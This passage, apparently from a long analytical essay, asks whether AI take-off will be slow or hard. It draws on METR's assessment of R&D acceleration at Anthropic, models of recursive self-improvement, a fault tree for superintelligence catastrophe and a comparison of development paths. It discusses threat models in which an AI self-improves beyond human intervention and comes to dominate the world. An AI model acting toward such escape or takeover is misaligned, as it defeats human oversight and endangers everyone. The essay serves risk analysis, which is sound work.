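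Naam's more important claim is that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's models could do grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they give it harder ones as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while the models get better. Four months is also a short period. The data are good evidence that AI is much less reliable in real research than on benchmarks, but weaker evidence about how quickly it is improving.

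### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

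Anthropic uses its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. The rise may also look more abrupt than the underlying improvement. If Claude could already do slightly less than half of many tasks, a modest gain would move them all into the "leads" category.

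Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider the assumption that AGI is far off. Anthropic has reached that point if "substantially" means AL3, but not if it means AL4.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending this much suggests that OpenAI finds the help valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster the research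 goes.

### When AI writes 80 per cent of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, and that each engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures don't by themselves show that research is going several times as fast.

The following invented project takes 100 hours without AI. AI writes code almost instantly, but people spend longer checking it.

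| Stage | No AI | AI writes 80% of the code | AI writes all the code | AI also halves checking and thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking and fixing it | 10 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Waiting for experiments | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Total hours | 100 | 86 | 81 | 58 |
| Speed | 1 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.72 |

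When AI writes 80 per cent of the code, the project goes only 16 per cent faster. Having AI write the other 20 per cent adds little. AI help with checking and thinking speeds the project up much more, but doesn't change AI's share of the code. With that help, experiments take up most of the remaining time.

Amdahl's law applies here too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The example could still understate the gain, because AI might shorten the experiments themselves or help researchers choose better ones.

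### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic also tests more directly whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic found that AI had not done so. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate was already a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

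Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

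The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Naam argues that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the best score on Epoch's index has risen steadily. But METR's data included unreleased models, which outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

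METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the change. The two findings are partly compatible, since laboratories spend on staff, data and experiments besides training compute.

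If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72, just short of a doubling. If the pace rose to 2.8, the top of the confidence interval, AI alone would have raised it to 2.44, more than a doubling. METR's numbers are therefore too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has passed its own test. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

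In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster employees don't make the whole company equally faster. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. It saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

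Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster too. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important estimate.

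### Is the feedback strong enough?

A laboratory can make progress twice as fast and still need ever more chips and people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if these inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Even fully automating research doesn't guarantee it, because improvements get harder to find.

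In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1,

which is the same threshold as a returns exponent *r* of 1.

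One estimate of the return to research comes from comparing two growth rates. Each year, algorithms have become about three times as efficient, while research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. The return is therefore about 1, so research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace.

They assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises capability as much as doubling training compute. Epoch's data imply that each doubling raises capability by about 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points on Epoch's index. To keep the pace from falling, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

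The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest to estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5. In the earlier search example, *g* would be 1.5, below the 2 needed, so progress would slow down without more chips or people.

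The first row of the next table gives the paper's estimate. Each other row changes one assumption, using figures from the paper except in the third row, which is an invented case.

| Assumption | Effort gained per point | Effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 9% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |
| All of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 19% | 15% |
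| Salaries are a third of research spending | 3% | 15% |

Two of the changes reverse the answer. The tenfold figure comes from one estimate of progress in the whole process of building a model. It seems too high here because, combined with the growth in training compute, it would have raised the index by about 25 points a year. The index actually rose by 14 to 16 points a year, much closer to the 17 or so that the threefold figure implies.

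The third row is a more serious concern. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If so, an average over 16 points understates the gain from the latest ones. The last row points the other way. Staff time is only one input to research, so making it four times as productive raises total effort by much less than four times. The fourfold figure is also self-reported and probably too high.

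The evidence therefore suggests that feedback is below the threshold, but not by a safe margin. In a METR research note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The feedback could also exceed the threshold briefly and then weaken. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, the other parts soon limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people, so large early gains are weak evidence that later gains will also be large.

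METR has looked for signs that AI is speeding up its own development in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already made very fast, and the models contributed little. People would have gained about 4 per cent for the same money.

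### From the laboratory to the economy

Christiano's test depends on world output, on which AI has had little visible effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. The four-year doubling in Christiano's test requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

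AI companies' revenue is growing much faster. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd likes this measure because revenue is hard to fake. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth does.

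AI progress in the laboratory may also take some time to affect the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Computers can check the results of narrow work, so narrow abilities could improve explosively while AI remains poor at work that requires judgement or involves unfamiliar situations. Output would then stay flat during the acceleration, unless AI used its narrow abilities to find a way to improve the broad ones. If that happened quickly, there would be almost no warning in economic data.

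### Readings that would point to each scenario

Most of these measures become more useful in combination, because a change in one can have several causes.

| Measurement | Slow take-off | Hard take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | Rises about 15 points a year while spending keeps growing | Rises faster and faster while spending stays flat |
| Research effort gained per index point | Stays well below 15% | Passes 15% and keeps rising |
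| Length of real tasks AI does reliably | Grows slowly from minutes to hours | Doubles every few months or faster |
| Share of research that AI leads | Rises, but progress hardly speeds up | Approaches 100% as progress keeps speeding up |
| World output | Grows by nearly 20% a year before AI far surpasses people | Grows by about 3% a year while laboratories accelerate |

Anthropic's reported doubling in the pace of progress is consistent with either a slow or a hard take-off. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, progress is fast but no longer accelerating. A second doubling by late 2027, without a matching rise in spending, would be much stronger evidence for a hard take-off, because catching up with rivals might explain the first doubling but is unlikely to explain another.

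These readings would miss a small group with a new method, because nobody would be collecting its data. They could also come too late at a large laboratory. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, longer than the shipping team's entire take-off, and METR's assessment appeared a week after they finished.

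## Comparing the development paths

METR could assess Anthropic because the company keeps records and let outsiders read them. Other routes to advanced AI would produce evidence of progress in factories or brain-scanning laboratories, or produce little evidence until late in development. We can compare the routes by asking the same questions about each: who or what finds the improvements, whether these speed up later ones, how much hardware is already available, whether weaker versions come first, and how soon rivals can copy the leader.

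### A fault tree for take-offs

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) sets out the possibilities as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a nuclear power plant might fail. The disaster is at the top, and each layer below it lists causes, some of which must occur together and some of which are enough alone.

The disaster here is a superintelligence that becomes able to dominate the world and then causes a catastrophe. One branch covers the take-off, which people fail to stop either because it is hard and leaves them no chance to intervene, or because it is soft and their interventions fail. Both kinds of take-off can happen because the AI gets more hardware, develops faster hardware or develops better software, rapidly in a hard take-off and gradually in a soft one. The shipping team's forty thousand copies are an example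 of a hard take-off through more hardware, and the search company's twenty years are an example of a soft take-off through better software.

Any one of the three causes is enough for a hard take-off, so removing one may help less than it seems. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is then 27 per cent, and eliminating all spare hardware would lower it only to 19 per cent. These figures are invented, since Barrett and Baum give no probabilities. The real causes also aren't independent, because better software, for example, could design faster chips.

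Barrett and Baum accept Shulman and Sandberg's argument that an AI created earlier would probably take off more softly, but add that its builders would have less time to learn how to make it safe. The starting points listed in the tree include a complete copy of a human brain, a partly brain-like AI, and a "self-improvement specialist" that is worse than people at most things but good at programming and AI research. Today's coding agents come closest to the specialist. The tree doesn't show which starting point leads to which kind of take-off, so judging that requires looking at each path.

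### Many services in place of one agent

All of these starting points are single systems that improve themselves. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could improve very quickly without any such system. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and specialised AI services can take these over one at a time. A better training service helps developers build a better chip-design service, whose chips make training cheaper, and neither service has to modify itself. For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability of the whole collection of services to provide new ones when they are needed.

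One of his examples is a translation service, which could have superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still only translate text. Its developers could collect data from every copy in use, train a new version centrally and test it before release.

Developing AI as separate services resembles a slow take-off in that each service is useful by itself and weaker ones come first. But Drexler doesn't expect it to be slow. Although applications need people to decide what they want, he thinks basic research could proceed with little human guidance, and he sees no obvious limit to its pace.

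In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes tools accumulating gradually, without sudden leaps. He adds that removing one bottleneck changes little, whereas removing all of them would be a revolution. Suppose research has ten stages of equal length, and automating a stage cuts its time to nothing. Automating the first stage makes research 11 per cent faster. Automating the fifth raises the speed from 1.7 to 2 times the original, and automating the ninth raises it from 5 to 10 times. Even if stages are automated at a steady pace, each one can therefore speed up research more than the last.

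Drexler wrote his report before language models became widely useful. A single model can now translate, program and review research, which weakens his claim that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of specialised services. Some people also want general agents, for example to earn money for them without supervision. His account of recursive improvement has held up better, since AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent both improved training software without rewriting themselves.

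### Copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation would mean copying a brain instead of designing an AI. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) defines it as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain. A laboratory would scan a brain, work out its circuits from the images and run them as a program.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum memo from 2026, estimates what this would take. It relies mainly on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). An AI model helped with the memo and wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations, so the figures are rough.

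A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections. Scanning one within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and destroy the brain, so a laboratory couldn't rescan it if the first scan had recorded the wrong information. The time needed for modelling is even harder to estimate. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly forty years, but the most advanced simulation reproduces only its basic movements and can't learn. The memo predicts that AGI will come first, and that even a superintelligent AI could easily need more than a year to finish the work, or about six months if everything went right.

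Working emulations might still arrive abruptly. Robin Hanson, who usually argues against hard take-offs, agrees with Yudkowsky that a small improvement could turn a useless emulation into a working one, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson expects investors to pay for large numbers of emulations as soon as the emulations can do productive work, and he calls this a sharp transition.

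*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports Bostrom's point that the amount of warning depends on the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling become ready. If hardware comes last, people will probably see emulated mice and monkeys first. If the last missing piece is an understanding of how neurons change as they learn, the scans and machines may already be available, so there may be less warning.

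However, few emulations could run at first. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 20,000 H100 chips. It projects that the world's AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations using all of them, or 20 using 1 per cent. Emulations could arrive suddenly, but growth would then be slow until each one needed far less hardware.

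### Factories that build factories

On another path, AI designs and makes the chips, power stations and robots it depends on, so more AI leads to more factories, which lead to more AI. Cotra makes this loop central to the slow view of take-off in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She notes that on this view people would see changes in the physical world before AI could fully automate science.

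Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year: tenfold because models become more efficient to run, and 2.5-fold because there is more hardware. Automated factories would directly raise only hardware growth. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in hardware takes seven and a half years. If automation halved the doubling time, it would take just under four. AI computing capacity has recently grown faster than 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every five months, but even at that rate a thousandfold increase takes more than four years.

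This loop is the most complete because it includes hardware production, but each cycle therefore includes time for construction. A hard take-off through this loop would require factories that could copy themselves within days or weeks. Molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds with individual molecules, might make such factories possible. On Cotra's fast view, though, AI invents this technology only after becoming vastly superhuman through software, so the factories would follow a hard take-off rather than cause it.

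### Six paths compared

The table adds three paths from earlier sections: language models with automated research inside companies, a low-compute brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, and development that resumes after a long halt.

| Path | What finds improvements | Do they feed back? | Is hardware ready? | Do weaker versions come first? | How soon can rivals copy? | Likely take-off |
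|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models and automated research | AI agents running searches, while people set the goals | Yes, but probably too weakly to accelerate without more chips or staff | Much, because the machines that train a model can run many copies | Yes, because companies sell successive models | Within months, because rivals use similar methods | Slow on present evidence, but could turn hard |
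| Many specialised services | Many tools, each with its own test | Yes, until the slowest remaining task holds them back | Some, because services can share existing data centres | Yes, because each service is useful alone | Within months, because services are on sale for rivals to study | Smooth, but possibly fast |
| Whole brain emulation | Experiments on brains, which are slow | Little until an emulation can do research | Little, because each copy needs about 20,000 chips | Perhaps not, because a faulty copy may be useless | Quickly with a stolen scan, otherwise perhaps years | Sudden arrival, then slow growth |
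| Brain-like algorithm | A small team's insight, then the system's own learning | It hardly matters if little research remains | Very much, if one chip can run a copy | Perhaps not, because language models do better until late | Within days if the code leaks, otherwise perhaps too late | Hard, if the first version is cheap |
| Return after a long halt | The same research as before | As before, but with more hardware for research | Much, if chip-making continued | Yes, but new versions may follow quickly | Quickly, if rivals kept their chips and staff | Faster than without the halt |
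| Automated chip and robot production | Engineering trials in factories | Yes, but every cycle includes construction | None to spare, because the path must build its own | Yes, because partly automated factories come first | Over years, because rivals need factories too | Slow |

### Working through the language-model path

This path has the best evidence because companies are already following it. Anthropic writes that increasingly delegating AI development to AI could, with enough compute, produce a system that designs its own successor. The company adds that it hasn't reached that point and that the outcome isn't inevitable.

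Most of the answers in the table's first row are fairly clear. They suggest that there would be plenty of early warning, and that the amount of research AI can do would then increase greatly once it matches human researchers. What happens after that depends mainly on feedback.

Suppose AI software has to double in efficiency ten times to go from human level to far beyond it, and the first doubling takes four months. Suppose also that chips and staff stay fixed, and that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace. The next table shows how long the ten doublings take if effort grows by less or more than that.

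| Growth in research effort with each doubling | Each wait compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | a third longer | 17 years |
| 2 times | the same | 3.3 years |
| 2.2 times | 9% shorter | 2.3 years |
| 3 times | a third shorter | 1 year |
| 4 times | half as long | 8 months |

The central estimate by Cunningham and colleagues corresponds to the top row. If all the recent productivity gain came from the newest models, the 2.2 row applies. The take-off is slow in both cases. Continued growth in chips and staff would shorten the 17 years considerably, but probably not to months. For a take-off within a year, research effort would have to at least triple with each doubling, twice the growth in the central estimate.

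Short cycles are necessary too. In the bottom row, the last doubling takes less than six hours. If no doubling can take less than a month, the total rises from 8 months to 14.

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson suggested that cycles could be short because AI can be improved without training a new model from scratch. A single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning (a brief extra round of training) or the software around a model often helped more in a particular field than using five times the training compute, and sometimes more than using 20 times. He considered the cost of experiments a more serious obstacle, but thought that abundant AI researchers might reduce it, for instance by catching mistakes before an experiment began and stopping it once the answer was clear.

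This conclusion would change if each generation of models added much more to research effort than the last and most of the gains came from improvements that didn't need a long training run. If only one of these were true, the take-off would probably still last more than a year.

### Working through the brain-like algorithm

Nobody has found a brain-like algorithm, so the case for one rests mostly on argument. If Byrnes is right that a copy needs only one chip, 1 per cent of the 40 million H100-equivalents could run 400,000 copies, while the same chips could run only 20 brain emulations. Feedback hardly matters on his account. Rivals could copy the code quickly, but only if they knew it existed.

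Which take-off a path makes more likely depends on whether weaker versions come first, and that depends on how inefficient the first working version is. Byrnes expects about ten H100s to train a human-level system in two weeks. Suppose instead, following Greenblatt's objection, that the first version needs 1,000 times as much computation. Ten chips would then take 38 years. To finish in two weeks, the team would need 10,000 chips, and whoever supplied them would probably learn about the project while the system was still weak.

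Getting back down to Byrnes's figure would take a thousandfold gain in efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year, as estimated for language models, this would take more than six years, and weaker versions could be in use throughout. If AI made the research ten times as fast, it would take seven to eight months.

A first version that needs few chips therefore makes a hard take-off likely, while one that needs many makes a slow take-off likely unless AI has already sped up research. Even a system that needs few chips would make a slow take-off likely if it learned slowly. If it had to learn by handling real objects, for example, it could not finish learning in two weeks unless many copies could pool their experience.

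A hard take-off is more likely on this path than on the others if someone finds the algorithm, but that may never happen. Greenblatt considers a sudden leap by a small team very unlikely.

### Tomasik's case for change across many sectors

Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, doubts that one insight could matter so much. He expects a soft take-off in which many parts of society change together as AI improves in small steps, though he doesn't rule out a hard one. One argument he finds convincing, from the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, is that an AI trying to become a superpower alone would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people. It would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most ambitious people do.

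Tomasik also answers six arguments for a hard take-off that he finds in Bostrom's book. One is that a key insight may be missing. He replies that neural networks developed in stages, and that even the most important advances in machine learning perhaps halved error rates, which is much less than the improvement a hard take-off needs.

Another argument for a hard take-off is that an AI might suddenly learn to read well enough to absorb the whole internet. Tomasik asks why, if this required the reading ability of a ten-year-old, an earlier AI with the ability of a six-year-old wouldn't already have read everything. The development of language models has since supported his objection, because developers trained them on vast amounts of text while the models could still barely write coherently.

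Bostrom also expects funding and the number of researchers to increase sharply once AI reaches human level. Tomasik thinks investors would act earlier, as they since have, and that new researchers would need years of training. He compares AI self-improvement to the world economy and the chip industry, where progress also helps produce further progress without exploding. He adds that improving a less intelligent system should be easier than improving an equal, so AI's improvement should, if anything, be "exploding" already.

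This last point doesn't account for how many researchers AI could add, but Tomasik considers that separately. He concedes that the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them are perhaps the best arguments for a take-off that looks fast to people. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. But he suggests that the gain could be a one-time boost and that slightly weaker AIs would help people respond. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, for example, an automatic circuit breaker stopped a fall that was too fast for people to follow.

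The remaining argument is that one focused project might advance faster than the rest of the world. Tomasik says this depends on how many people a given advance requires. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took about 15 people roughly four years, or about 60 person-years. Byrnes estimates that the whole step to superintelligence would take at most 30.

Tomasik's case is persuasive for language models, services and factories, where weaker versions are useful on their own. It is less so for brain emulation and a brain-like algorithm, because it assumes that general intelligence does not depend on a set of parts that are useless until all are in place. It also gives more reason to expect that many organisations would take part than that the process would last decades, since all sectors could change together within two years.

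### How far rivals lag behind

Many organisations can share in a take-off only if they have similarly capable AI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models overall. At the recent pace, the length of task AI can complete doubles about once in that time. Rivals with suitable hardware can still compete with a gap of that size.

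If progress becomes twice as fast, a four-month lag grows from one doubling to two. The shipping team's take-off lasted five weeks, so it would have ended before a rival four months behind began its own. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that if a six-month lead in AI produced a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

The real lag may also be longer than it looks, because companies use models internally before releasing them. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an equally good open-weight model appears in September, the lag looks like four months but is actually eight.

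Internal use can also make a gradual advance look sudden. If a laboratory's models improve by 15 points a year on Epoch's index and it releases one every four months, outsiders see steps of five points. If it then keeps two models for its own research and releases only the third, its staff still see steps of five points, but outsiders see no progress for a year and then a jump of 15 points, which corresponds to an eightfold increase in task length.

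Outsiders already face a version of this problem, because some of the evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up comes from models it hasn't released. A laboratory may hold back its best model because it is so useful for research, so governments could ask laboratories to report each new model's test scores when they start using it internally.

### Where comparisons go wrong

Ranking the paths by a single factor can easily give the wrong order. Automated factories look the most explosive if only feedback is considered, because their loop includes nearly everything AI needs, but construction slows every cycle. The lack of weaker versions, taken alone, makes brain emulation look like a hard take-off, but a laboratory with 500,000 chips could run only 25 copies.

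A path's speed can also change, because a search-centred path may lead into a different path. Suppose a company's research has a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a much better learning algorithm, which amounts to a 40 per cent chance over ten years. If automated researchers make the search five times as fast, the chance rises to 23 per cent in a single year and 92 per cent over ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slow take-off can last long enough to turn into a hard one.

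The company would also be in a much stronger position than Byrnes's small team. Most small groups could not run a first version that needed 10,000 chips for two weeks, but it would use only 2 per cent of the chips at a laboratory with 500,000. The wastefulness of first versions, which Greenblatt raises as an objection, would therefore offer little protection, although rivals and regulators would have years of experience with capable AI.

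Brain emulation could change in a similar way, because researchers who worked out how neurons learn might build a brain-like algorithm long before they could copy a whole brain. Any judgement about a path should therefore be dated, and revised when a laboratory's agents move from tuning a known design to searching for new ones.
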